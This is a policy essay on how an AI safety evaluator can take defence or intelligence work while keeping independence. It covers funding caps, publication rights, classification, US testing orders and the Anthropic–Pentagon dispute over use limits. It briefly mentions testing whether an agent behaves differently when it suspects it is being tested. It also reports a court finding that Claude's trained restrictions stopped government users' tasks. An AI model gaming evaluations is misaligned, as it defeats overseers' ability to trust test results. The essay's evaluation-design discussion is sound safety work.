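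An intermediary can also change after an organisation has chosen it. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that in April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days, and that in May the Commerce Department took down a web section about the new agreements. In June officials told CAISI to pause its public reports, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The next director resigned within months.

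By November CAISI had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that, according to two former officials, the administration had asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Some people think this could bring the centre more money and prominence, while critics fear that officials will alter or mute its findings to suit the technology industry. A safety organisation that began working with CAISI in spring because it was a civilian measurement body would have had good reason to reconsider by autumn.

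### The NSA's part in Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order that set up another testing system, this one for AI models' hacking abilities. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), or Executive Order 14409, it works as follows:

1. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, develop a classified process for measuring those abilities.
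2. They set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer that chooses to take part can ask the government whether its model is covered.
4. If it is, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners".
5. The government and the developer choose these partners together, partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

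The NSA's director has the most power in this system. Three agencies build the tests, but the order leaves the "determination" to the director, who must consult several other officials but does not need their agreement. It is slightly ambiguous what "determination" covers, because the preceding sentence is about setting the threshold, not judging a particular model. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) takes it to cover both. On that plausible reading, one military intelligence official sets the secret standard and decides which models meet it.

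The order does not mention CAISI. CAISI's parent, NIST, is only one of the bodies that the three lead agencies must consult. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the review period would give agencies time to probe models for offensive as well as defensive uses. A safety organisation that contributed a test might therefore help the NSA learn which models are best at attacking other countries' computers.

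Taking part is voluntary, and the order rules out compulsory licences. Companies may still feel pressure to join, because the administration has required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities, according to the same analysis.

Outsiders can check very little of this. The administration finished the detailed framework in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* that the NSA's deputy director did not say which companies were participating. The framework was still secret in mid-October, and Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, testing institutes abroad could lose access to the models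 because of an American rule they are not allowed to read.

The order also shows that a more distant arrangement is not always more open. An evaluator with a direct military contract and the right to publish could show outsiders far more than one that contributed to this system, even though the system looks partly civilian because the Treasury is listed first among the lead agencies.

### Would defence-funded research centres be independent?

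In October the Federation of American Scientists proposed that the Defense Department name some federally funded research and development centres as outside assessors of the government's AI evaluation standards. Universities and nonprofits run these centres mainly for a government sponsor. The federation's examples include MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and centres run by MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses.

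The proposal is modelled on FedRAMP, in which outside assessors examine a cloud service before a federal agency decides whether to authorise it. Cleared officials would likewise make the final decision under the proposal. The federation admits that adding another assessor would take time and money, but thinks this is manageable because the centres already have secure buildings, technical staff and defence contracts. It also wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners, so that outsiders could judge whether a company deserved early access.

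The federation argues that the centres would have no stake in the result, because their sponsoring agreements restrict outside work and they do not depend on AI developers for money. That is a good argument that they are independent of developers, but the same restriction makes them more dependent on the government. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which would choose the assessors, and the federation points out that the centres already work with the agencies responsible for the benchmark. A centre that told the NSA's director that the threshold was wrong would be criticising part of its sponsor's department.

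The centres might well reach honest findings, since their engineers can recognise a bad test and have professional reputations to protect. They would have less freedom to choose what to test, because the order limits the benchmark to hacking abilities. They could also publish little about a classified standard. The proposal would probably catch technical errors, which is useful, but it would not give the public an independent result.

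It would help if a sponsor outside the Defense Department chose and paid the assessors, and if the assessors could send written disagreements to the congressional committees that are allowed to read secret material. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a separate body to accredit and fund evaluators, which might go further. The federation designed it mainly to stop AI companies from choosing their own testers. If a defence ministry paid into such a body and the body picked the tester, the ministry could not reward a favourable report with another contract.

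Britain has kept a civilian institute at the centre of its AI oversight. Transformer describes the AI Security Institute, whose name and mandate have changed since it began, as the government's main office for overseeing the most advanced AI. It has about eight times CAISI's budget and has published results such as its comparison of Chinese models with leading closed ones. The Conscium trial, by contrast, reaches the security services through a government venture fund. An outsider can therefore tell the institute's published research from a test that a security fund has paid for. This gives a safety organisation a clearer choice of partner than the American system does, though it does not prove that the institute keeps its distance from the armed forces in private.

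### Contracts and staff on the inside

A testing contract lets a ministry find out how its agent behaves with its own documents. The tester can also investigate why the agent failed, which is hard to do from a published score.

Contracts differ most in where the testing happens. If the evaluator tests the agent on the evaluator's own computers with invented documents, the evaluator keeps the full record and could later show it to another researcher. If the test runs on a secret network, the ministry keeps the record, and a security officer may read the tester's notes before the tester can take them out of the building. Testing on a secret network is more realistic but much harder for anyone else to check. An evaluator can start with invented documents and ask for real ones only if the first results are inconclusive.

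Organisations can work even more closely with a defence body by placing staff inside it. OpenAI's security-cleared safety researchers are to stay involved with the models it supplies for classified use, and some companies' engineers already work alongside US forces. They may notice a fault within hours, or hear that officers have started using a system for something nobody tested. They can warn the officers immediately instead of waiting for a report.

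However, an organisation that lends researchers to a military unit may learn almost nothing. The researchers cannot discuss secret findings with colleagues who lack clearance, often including staff from other countries. They take instructions from military managers, and over time may come to see the unit's problems as their own. Outsiders cannot tell whether a researcher on loan prevented a disaster or only helped the unit work faster.

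Lending staff may be justified when a fault could soon kill people and nobody can find it from outside. The organisation should then keep paying the researcher, set a return date, and keep that person away from other developers' confidential models. A civilian government institute may be unable to refuse if a minister orders it to lend someone, but it can still follow the same rules.

### Moving the invented evaluator one step back

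The ministry has offered the hypothetical evaluator a direct testing contract, the fourth arrangement in the table. The agent drafts briefings for intelligence analysts, so its work is several steps from a decision to use force. After consulting its partners, the evaluator has narrowed the job to testing whether the agent behaves differently when it suspects it is being tested.

The evaluator could move one step further away by working through its existing partner, the civilian government institute. The evaluator would write the test using invented documents and publish the method, but give the institute some secret questions so the agent's supplier couldn't train on them. The ministry's staff would run the test on the real agent while someone from the institute watched. They would agree on the number of runs beforehand, so nobody could repeat the test until the agent passed and report only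 the last result. The institute would sign the findings, and the evaluator would be responsible only for the method.

This would also cost less. If the design took two people instead of five, it would cost $600,000 at the evaluator's current income per staff member, and the institute could pay that from its own budget. The project would then provide a sixteenth of the evaluator's income, rather than a seventh under the original offer.

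The drawback is that the evaluator would never see the agent fail, so it might miss a pattern that its own staff would have recognised. The work would then probably be worth less to the people it protects. We can use the earlier sum to check whether the extra distance is worth this loss. As before, there is a 50% chance that someone else would do the work equally well, and losing an important partner would count as a loss of 40. The other numbers are again guesses.

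| Design | Value of the work | Chance of losing the partner | Expected gain | Expected loss | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct contract | 10 | 10% | 5 | 4 | +1 |
| Through the institute, if partners see it as separate | 8 | 4% | 4 | 1.6 | +2.4 |
| Through the institute, if they do not | 8 | 10% | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The redesign is better than the direct contract if partners believe that the institute is separate from the military. If military officers sit in on the institute's tests, as they may at CAISI, partners may see no difference. The evaluator would then have made its work less useful without reducing the risk. It should ask the institute who attends its tests and who receives the raw results, and tell its partners the answers before they form a view of the project.

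Even if partners trust the institute, the direct contract becomes the better choice once the value of the indirect work falls below 5.2, assuming a 4% chance of losing the partner. The value could fall that far if the ministry refused to let the institute watch the test, because nobody outside the ministry would then know whether its staff had run it properly.

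## Setting terms on money and publication

Whether the hypothetical evaluator works for the ministry directly or through the civilian institute, someone in government will pay for the test and someone will decide who may read the result. The funding can affect publication, because an evaluator that needs next year's fee may not even ask to publish a bad result, whereas healthy reserves would let it insist.

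### How a funder can affect results without giving orders

A funder can influence research without telling anyone what to find, for example by choosing the question. A ministry may pay to learn how often an agent invents sources but not whether analysts notice, and the second answer could be more damaging. Researchers may also censor themselves. A tester may call a fault "notable" rather than "serious" because the system belongs to a client. A manager who fears that the client won't renew the contract may drop a difficult test that nobody asked for.

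The best evidence on sponsorship comes from medicine. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) lists the points at which a drug company can affect a study, from the framing of the question and the design to selective reporting and "spin" in the conclusions. To measure the overall effect, Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* collected 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. Those papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

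| Outcome | Risk ratio, industry against other sponsors | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results on whether the treatment works favour the sponsor | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Overall conclusions favour the sponsor | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Results on harms favour the sponsor | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Conclusions agree with the study's own results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |

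A risk ratio of 1.27 means that if 50 of every 100 independent studies favoured a treatment, about 64 of every 100 sponsored ones would. The reviewers rated this evidence as moderate quality and the evidence on conclusions as low quality. The estimate for harms is too uncertain to be useful.

The sponsored studies were similar to the others in how they assigned patients to treatments, and better at blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who got which treatment. Cochrane concludes that standard quality checks cannot explain the bias. A company could compare its drug with a weak alternative and still run the trial perfectly. An AI tester could similarly compare an agent with an outdated one, or give the agent only tidy documents.

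A study's conclusions can also be unsound even when its numbers are sound. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* reviewed animal experiments and found larger benefits in the independent ones. Yet 18 of the 19 industry-funded studies drew conclusions that favoured the drug, compared with 21 of the 28 independent studies. That difference could just about be due to chance, but it fits Cochrane's finding that the conclusions of sponsored studies agree less often with their results.

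More recent trials show a similar pattern. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports favourable results in 279 of 303 trials that industry funded alone (92%) and 85 of 106 that it funded jointly with others (80%). The difference may arise because other funders restrain companies, or because companies choose to fund alone the trials they expect to succeed.

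These figures apply only partly to defence money. A drug company earns more when its drug does well in a trial. A ministry uses the system it is testing, and its own soldiers may die if the tester misses a fault, so it has good reason to want to hear about faults. But the office within the ministry that bought the agent will want it to pass, and so will a minister who has praised it in public. The same ministry might welcome an alarming result about a rival country's model. It is hard to predict which way defence money would bias an evaluator, so nobody should use the 1.27 figure to adjust its results.

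### What happened when the US Navy paid for research on whales

At least one study has examined defence-funded research itself. The US Navy's sonars kill marine mammals, and the Navy provides about half of the world's funding for research on those animals. *Conflict of interest in research on anthropogenic noise and marine mammals* (Wade, Whitehead and Weilgart, 2010) examined six reviews of the effects of noise and the original papers they cited. The reviews were 2.3 times more likely to cite a paper as finding no effect if the military had funded it.

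The Acoustic Ecology Institute's *Bias in Military (or Conservation) Funded Ocean Noise Research* looks more closely at the same results. Fewer than 30% of the 67 military-funded papers found no effect, and about half found one. Much of the bias came from work that military institutions carried out themselves. Among outside researchers with military money, "no effect" findings were 1.64 times as common as in all other studies, a difference that was not statistically significant. The 19 papers funded by conservation organisations were the most one-sided group, and nearly all of them reported only harm.

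This is mildly encouraging for an evaluator that takes a ministry's fee but keeps its own staff and offices, and it is an argument against placing researchers inside a military unit. But the study is small and covers one navy and one subject, and a non-significant result doesn't prove that the money had no effect.

The Acoustic Ecology Institute points out that the study also doesn't measure which questions researchers choose. One researcher might look for the loudest sound from which an animal's hearing recovers within minutes, while another looks for the quietest sound that changes its behaviour. Both can be careful and honest, but a navy will find the first answer more convenient. Similarly, a ministry could ask how many mistakes analysts can tolerate in a briefing, when it would be more useful to ask how many of those mistakes would lead someone to attack the wrong place.

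Even objective work may not keep the public's trust. *Marine Mammal Science and Noise*, a contribution to a scientists' mailing list, argues that people would understandably see a conflict of interest even if every Navy-funded scientist were completely objective. The evaluator therefore has to limit how much military money it takes, as well as control how it behaves after taking it.

### METR's funding rules as a model

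METR has some of the clearest funding rules among AI evaluators. It takes no money from AI companies and now also refuses donations that employees of the leading AI companies make or direct. Earlier, in an undated fundraising post, METR said it would accept gifts from such employees if they were not senior decision-makers and their gifts together came to less than half of its funding.

METR does accept free use of the companies' models, for general research as well as for evaluations, and the fundraising post named this as a source of conflicting incentives. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) gives an unusually frank account of the effects. Because METR needed good working relationships with the companies, it offered them a "silent exit" option, which presumably let a company drop out without any announcement, and set "a relatively high bar" for contesting their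 redactions. A ministry could gain similar influence over an evaluator by controlling access to the ministry's systems, even if the evaluator charged nothing.

METR also takes some money from civilian government bodies. Britain's AI Security Institute is among its supporters, and a contract to advise the European AI Office provides a small part of its income. METR's summary of its funding lists no defence body and states no rule on defence money. An evaluator that expects offers from defence ministries should publish its rule beforehand, because otherwise staff and donors will learn it only when the evaluator signs a contract.

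Secrecy about funding would make this worse. METR sorts information, including about funding, into six levels of confidentiality, from public to restricted within the organisation (*How we protect confidential information*, 2026). Such a system is sensible for a donor's private details, but an evaluator should make the existence, source and size of every military contract public.

Apollo Research charges the organisations it evaluates but limits their influence in other ways. It refuses work if payment depends on the outcome, accepts no separate grants or investments from clients, and doesn't let staff evaluate a client in which they have a financial interest. Other organisations combine different sources of funding. Epoch AI, which studies AI progress, gets most of its money from grants and donations but also has paid contracts with companies such as Google and with government departments,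 according to its *Support us*.

The closest case of defence research funding is AE Studio, a company whose alignment projects DARPA funded in 2026. AE Studio is a business, so it differs from METR in more than its funding. The projects were short, which should make it easier for researchers who dislike the terms to finish and leave. But a company that hopes for more funding has a reason to please DARPA. METR avoids similar pressure from AI companies by refusing their money.

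The invented evaluator could combine these rules. It could follow METR and accept no general donations from any organisation whose systems it tests. For a specific job, it could follow Apollo and charge a fee that doesn't depend on what it finds. The contract should tie payments to dates, because a ministry that pays only when it "accepts" the final report can withhold the money until the evaluator changes the wording to suit it.

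### How much military money is too much?

The invented evaluator has $9 million in yearly income and $3 million in reserves. If it loses a fee but keeps the staff it hired with the money, the number of months its reserves will last is

months = 12 × reserves / yearly fee

| Yearly fee | Share of the evaluator's new income | Months the reserves would last |
|---|---|---|
| $0.6 million | 6% | 60 |
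| $1.5 million | 14% | 24 |
| $3 million | 25% | 12 |
| $4.5 million | 33% | 8 |

The $1.5 million offer looks manageable, since two years is long enough to look for other funders. Trouble is more likely if the work goes well and the ministry triples the contract. At $4.5 million, the evaluator would have eight months to find them, and its leaders would know this whenever they had to decide whether to publish something embarrassing. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) estimates that each of METR's main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026. A $4.5 million contract could pay for almost an entire research programme of that size, and all its staff would depend on one ministry for their jobs.

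To set a cap on the fee, the evaluator first has to estimate how long it would need to replace the money. If it needs 18 months, its reserves could cover the loss of a fee of up to $2 million a year, or 18% of its income.

That calculation assumes that everyone else keeps paying. But the contract may also drive away donors, and the evaluator might lose them at about the same time as the ministry. Suppose it would lose a tenth of its present income, $900,000 a year. The reserves must then cover both losses for a year and a half:

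1.5 × (fee + $0.9 million) = $3 million

The highest safe fee is now $1.1 million, or 11% of income, and the ministry's offer is too large.

The evaluator could still accept the offer if the ministry agreed to give six months' paid notice before ending the contract. The reserves would have to replace the lost donations for 18 months, at a cost of $1.35 million, but the fee for only 12 months. That would leave $1.65 million, enough to replace an annual fee of $1.5 million. The notice clause would raise the annual fee the evaluator could safely accept by about half a million dollars.

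Saving part of the fee would also help. If the evaluator spent only $1 million of it in the first year and put $500,000 into its reserves, it would have $3.5 million to cover a gap of $1 million a year. That would last 42 months if its other funders stayed. An organisation comes to depend on the money it spends, so a large fee does less damage if it doesn't lead to a large permanent staff.

The 18 months and the lost tenth are guesses, and another evaluator would get a different cap. Whatever the figure, the cap should apply to all military money combined. Otherwise, contracts with an army, an intelligence agency and a defence investment fund could each stay below 11% but together make up a quarter of the budget. The board should set the cap before the first contract, because choosing a limit will be much harder once people's salaries depend on military money. It should also publish the actual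 share every year.

If the evaluator also relies on the ministry's computers or data, the board should estimate the cost of replacing them and count it as part of the fee.

### How true findings can mislead

Suppose the evaluator runs 20 tests on an agent, and the agent passes 12 and fails eight. The ministry allows the evaluator to publish all the passes but only two of the failures. Every published result is true, but a reader who adds them up will find that the agent passed 12 of 14 tests, or 86%, when it actually passed 12 of 20, or 60%.

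The general formula is

apparent pass rate = p / (p + s × (1 − p))

where p is the real pass rate and s is the share of failures that the ministry lets through. In the example, p is 0.6 and s is 0.25. If s falls to zero, every agent that passes at least one test will appear to pass them all. More careful testing would not solve this, because the error comes from what readers never see.

Readers can notice missing results if they know how many tests took place. Someone who sees 14 results from an announced 20 will ask about the other six. The evaluator should therefore publish a list of planned tests before running the first one, even if the list has to leave out sensitive details.

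Government funders put pressure on researchers, and some of the evidence comes from work with no military connection. In *He who pays the piper calls the tune*, McCrabb, Mooney and colleagues (2021) surveyed researchers who had run trials to improve people's diet, exercise, sexual health or use of tobacco, alcohol and drugs. They contacted researchers from 208 trials, and 104 replied. Of the 98 who answered the questions on suppression, 18 reported at least one attempt by a funder to suppress or alter their trial's findings.

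The true rate could be anywhere from 9% to 59%, depending on what the people who didn't reply had experienced. The survey also missed any trial whose funder had blocked publication, because McCrabb and colleagues started from published papers. Authors reported pressure most often when they were funded by government agencies that do something other than fund research, such as health departments. Nine authors with such funding reported it (28%), compared with five (19%) of those funded by dedicated research agencies, though this difference could be due to chance. A defence ministry resembles the first group, since it runs the programmes that the research might criticise.

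Delaying publication can be enough to change a decision. McCrabb and colleagues recount a British case from *Missing Evidence* (2016), an inquiry by the retired judge Stephen Sedley into government-commissioned research. Parliament made a critical decision on minimum alcohol prices without key findings because the Department of Health had deliberately delayed their publication.

The seven kinds of pressure in the survey are a useful checklist for a testing contract.

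| What the funder did | Authors who reported it | What the evaluator's contract can say |
|---|---|---|
| Showed reluctance to publish results it considered unfavourable | 9 | The evaluator may publish without the ministry's approval once the review period ends |
| Asked for conclusions that suited it better | 6 | The evaluator writes the conclusions, and the ministry may publish a reply |
| Delayed the findings until a better time | 5 | The review lasts a fixed number of days |
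| Tried to discredit members of the team | 4 | The ministry sends complaints about staff to the evaluator's board in writing |
| Asked the researcher to leave out unfavourable findings | 3 | The ministry may remove material only on listed grounds |
| Discouraged the researcher from presenting to interested groups | 3 | The evaluator chooses its audiences |
| Demanded changes to methods that would probably help its case | 2 | Both sides agree on the methods before the first test |

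A contract protects the team least against attempts to discredit it, because an official can make those attempts in a private conversation. The evaluator's best protection is a public record of what it planned to test and how.

### Classification and security clearances

The hardest restriction to negotiate is classification, a government's decision to keep information secret because its release could damage national security. In the United States, people can see classified information only if they have a security clearance, which the government grants after a background check, and need that particular material for their work. People with clearances sign a lasting secrecy agreement and usually have to submit writing on related subjects for official review before publishing it. Breaking these rules can be a crime.

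At least one senior person who doesn't run the project should be cleared to read its results. Otherwise the evaluator's directors may not know what the testers found when they decide whether to continue. The evaluator should also keep some researchers away from all secret material, so they can go on publishing about similar systems without having to remember whether they learned something from a public paper or a secret file.

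The timing of classification matters too. An evaluator can refuse secret work if the ministry classifies it before the contract, but if the ministry decides after seeing a bad result, the evaluator has already spent a year on a report that outsiders may not read.

### The American rule of 1985

A US directive from the Cold War deals with this problem. American officials worried that the Soviet bloc was acquiring Western technology for military use, and some of its intelligence gathering targeted universities. A National Academy of Sciences study had found that open scientific communication contributed little to the loss of technology. President Reagan responded with NSDD-189, the *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985). It covers "fundamental research", meaning basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and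 share widely.

The directive says that the products of fundamental research should stay unrestricted as far as possible. If national security requires control over federally funded fundamental research at universities and laboratories, the government must impose it by classifying the research. Agencies must decide whether to classify the work before they award the money. If they don't classify it, they may not restrict how researchers conduct or report it unless a statute allows it.

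The rule has weaknesses. Agencies must also review existing grants periodically for possible classification, so a project that starts in the open can become secret. The exception for statutes allows other controls, such as those on exports. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, warned early on that the directive and its accompanying memo contained a loophole for the administration.

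Officials have also had to remind the Pentagon of the rule repeatedly. After the attacks of September 2001, universities complained of growing limits on publication and on foreign researchers. In June 2008 the under secretary John Young told defence agencies not to impose such limits on unclassified fundamental research, according to *DoD Renounces Security Restrictions on Unclassified Research*, from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). Less than two years later the Pentagon issued a nearly identical memo, and FAS (2010) could not tell why. In August 2025 the department again told officials, in new guidance, to avoid publication reviews for such research unless a law or regulation required them, according to COGR (2025), an association of American research institutions.

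NSDD-189 remains in force, but the government has become stricter about whom researchers work with. The Department of War's *Decision Matrix to Inform Fundamental Research Proposal Mitigation Decisions* (2026) still uses the 1985 definition of fundamental research. It also forbids the department to fund such research in collaboration with any organisation on a long set of government lists, many of which concern Chinese companies and institutions. If a lead researcher has published with someone from a listed organisation in the past five years, the department must require steps to reduce the risk, but it may not reject the proposal for that reason alone. The department released the matrix on 9 March 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *Department of War updates its research security decision matrix* (2026). Later that year, the department ordered 30 academic institutions to audit their ties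 with foreign organisations of concern and report by 31 August, or risk losing eligibility for federal research money.

A university group that takes Pentagon money may therefore be free to publish but unable to choose all its co-authors. An evaluator with partners in five countries should check the lists before applying for a grant.

The directive would probably not protect the invented evaluator's contract, even if the ministry were American. The 1985 definition of fundamental research excludes "product utilization", and testing a particular agent that analysts are about to use looks more like that than like fundamental research. The evaluator would have to write its own protection into the contract, but it could still copy the directive's best idea, that the government decides on secrecy before the work starts and otherwise does not restrict the results.

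US export rules give American evaluators another reason to be careful about the wording. The rules can require a licence before someone shares technology with a foreign national, even a colleague in the same office. Mayer Brown's *Fundamental Research, National Security, and the Quiet Shift Facing Universities* (2026) explains that fundamental research is exempt only if the researchers have not accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. A university group that lets a ministry veto its paper could lose the exemption for that research, and might then need a licence to discuss it with a foreign student. A lawyer should read the clause before anyone signs, because even one that looks like a minor courtesy to the sponsor could cause serious legal trouble.

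### Terms for a publication right

A publication right guarantees that researchers may publish their findings, sometimes after a review. These terms would give the invented evaluator a reasonably strong one:

1. The ministry has 30 days to review a report. If it does not reply, the evaluator may publish. The ministry can ask for one extension of 15 days, with reasons in writing.
2. The ministry may remove only three kinds of material: information that it had classified before the test began, personal data, and details that would help someone attack the agent. For the last of these, the restriction ends when the ministry fixes the fault or after 90 days, whichever comes first.
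3. The evaluator may always state that it tested the agent, who paid and how many passages the ministry removed. It may also state whether those passages would change its conclusion.
4. If the ministry classifies the results later, the evaluator may stop work and keep the fee for what it has done.
5. The evaluator may report a serious danger at once, through a route that both sides have agreed on.

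The review period can be short because the ministry's staff will have followed the tests. METR gave companies a draft of its public risk report one week before publication, but it had already negotiated redactions. It sent the draft to notify the companies, not to seek their approval. A ministry may have to consult several offices, so a month is more realistic.

The third term does the most to prevent false impressions like the one the 20 tests would create. METR's risk report includes a statement about redactions, which can be "qualified" if the companies removed something that matters. However, METR admits that some interesting details supporting its main claims were removed without a qualification or any other note. That may be reasonable for small details, but readers have to trust METR's judgement about what is small. Counting every removed passage would take little extra work, and readers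 would have to take less on trust.

The evaluator should also agree on the exact wording of this statement with the ministry before testing begins. It could read, "The ministry removed four passages, and at least one would make our conclusion less favourable." An official who has just read an unfavourable report might argue that even this sentence reveals a secret, but that argument is harder to make if the ministry approved the wording a year earlier.

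No contract can permit researchers to break secrecy laws, so the fifth term must name a person or body that can lawfully receive the report. The recipient should have the right clearance and enough power to stop the agent's use, such as an inspector general or a legislative committee that may read secret material. The recipient must not answer to the office that bought the agent. If a fault could kill someone soon, the evaluator should be able to report it the same day, without waiting for the 30-day review.

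Some dangers will affect civilians as well. The ministry's agent may run on a commercial model that hospitals also use, and the evaluator may find a fault in the model itself. Intelligence officers could want to keep that fault secret so they can exploit it in other countries' systems. The contract should let the evaluator warn the model's developer privately, and the evaluator should decline the work if the ministry refuses to include this term.

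If the civilian institute signs the findings instead, it needs most of these rights, because the evaluator's published method would not show readers how the agent performed. The evaluator should read the institute's agreement with the ministry before handing over any secret test questions.

The evaluator can then use the earlier calculation to judge how much secrecy to accept. In the version where partners trust the institute, the work was worth 8, there was a 50% chance that someone else would do it equally well, and the expected loss of trust was 1.6. Because of that 50% chance, only half the work's value counts, so the work has to be worth at least 3.2 to make up for the lost trust. If nobody outside the ministry could see the results, the work would still have some value, because the ministry might fix the agent. But if more than 60% of the work's value came from what other people would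 learn, this secrecy would bring its value below 3.2, and the evaluator should turn it down.

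## Limiting what the military may do with the work

A right to publish lets an evaluator tell the public what it found, but the ministry can still use those findings in ways the evaluator would object to. To prevent that, the evaluator needs a use limit, a contract term that forbids specified uses of a system or of research results. The best evidence on whether such limits hold comes from the AI companies that supply the Pentagon. One of them, Anthropic, insisted on two limits in early 2026. The Pentagon cancelled Anthropic's contracts, and the two have been in court since March.

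### What four companies agreed to in July 2025

In July 2025 Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI each signed an agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million. The Intercept sued to obtain the documents and describes them in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. The documents run to more than 400 pages, and the government heavily redacted many of them. The companies promised prototypes for purposes ranging from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting".

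The agreements cover much more than software. The Pentagon may give the companies test datasets, briefings on missions and threats, and its plans for adopting AI. In return, the companies comment on those plans, report how their models perform and predict how the technology will develop. Google also agreed to brief the Pentagon on how adversaries use AI. Engineers and policy experts from all four companies join military staff in tabletop exercises, where they talk through an imagined crisis.

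The companies must also provide "risk forecasting", predicting the dangers of their future models so that the Pentagon can avoid "strategic surprise". A safety organisation could do similar work. Heidy Khlaaf told The Intercept that companies have a conflict of interest when they report on their own risks. In Khlaaf's view, their forecasts have so far offered little evidence and have focused on risks that suit their interests, such as an AI arms race. Khlaaf wants independent assessors to do the forecasting.

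A company knows things about its unreleased models that no outsider does, so its forecasts are useful. But it has little reason to disclose a fault that could cost it $200 million. The same conflict of interest weakens limits on how the military may use its models, because a company that accuses the military of breaking a limit may lose it as a customer.

### Anthropic's two limits

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. Anthropic gave them looser rules than it gave its other customers. By January 2026 the policy for military users allowed them to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive hacking. It still forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system would select and attack targets by itself. The Pentagon had not treated these limits as a danger, according to the U.S. District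 Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). After vetting Anthropic for 18 months, it had granted the company a Top Secret facility clearance while the limits were in force.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its limits and accept "all lawful uses" for a new deployment. Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, made this a general policy on 9 January 2026, when he told officials in a memorandum to put "any lawful use" into every contract through which the department buys AI services.

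An "any lawful use" term lets the military use a system for any purpose the law allows, and the military's own lawyers are usually the first to decide what the law allows. Suppose the law lets an agency buy records of people's movements from private companies. A team of analysts might read a few hundred records, while an AI model could combine millions into a profile of each person in a city. An "any lawful use" term would allow this profiling, which a ban on mass surveillance would forbid.

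Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a similar argument in emails to the Pentagon, writing that AI enables surveillance that existing law was not written to address. His objection to autonomous weapons was more technical, because Anthropic did not think Claude could operate them reliably, and a mistake could kill people.

The Pentagon's spokesperson, Sean Parnell, said in February that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The Pentagon and Anthropic may therefore have disagreed less about how the military would use Claude than about who would have the final say. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, later said that Anthropic's leaders had proposed in December that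 officials call the company in real time to ask for an exception. A commander in the middle of an operation could hardly depend on such a call. But the court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought control over operations beyond the limits in its usage policy.

The dispute came to a head within two weeks:

- On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". Otherwise the Pentagon would either label the company a supply-chain risk or declare it essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without limits.
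- On 26 February Anthropic refused. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.
- On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for some to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company.
- On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon then told its units to remove Claude within 180 days.

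On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of the contract and wrote "I think we are very close here".

### Why both rulings can stand

Hegseth had used two laws against Anthropic, so the company had to challenge him in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled against the government on 27 August 2026. The law in that case defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system, and Lin found that Anthropic did not fit the definition. The government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic could reach its models through a back door. Once the military has installed a Claude model, the company cannot see the prompts, change the model or shut it down.

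Lin also found that officials had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by punishing it for criticising them, and had not given it a chance to respond first. The ruling blocked Trump's ban across the government and Hegseth's order to contractors, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The ruling left the Pentagon free to buy its AI from another company.

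The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, reached the opposite result by two votes to one on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, pointed out that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude and that these restrictions had stopped government users' tasks more than once. A dispute over whether the contract allowed the military to use Claude in an operation abroad had also left the Pentagon unsure whether the model would work when needed. Press reports identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. An Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's role in it, although Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection.

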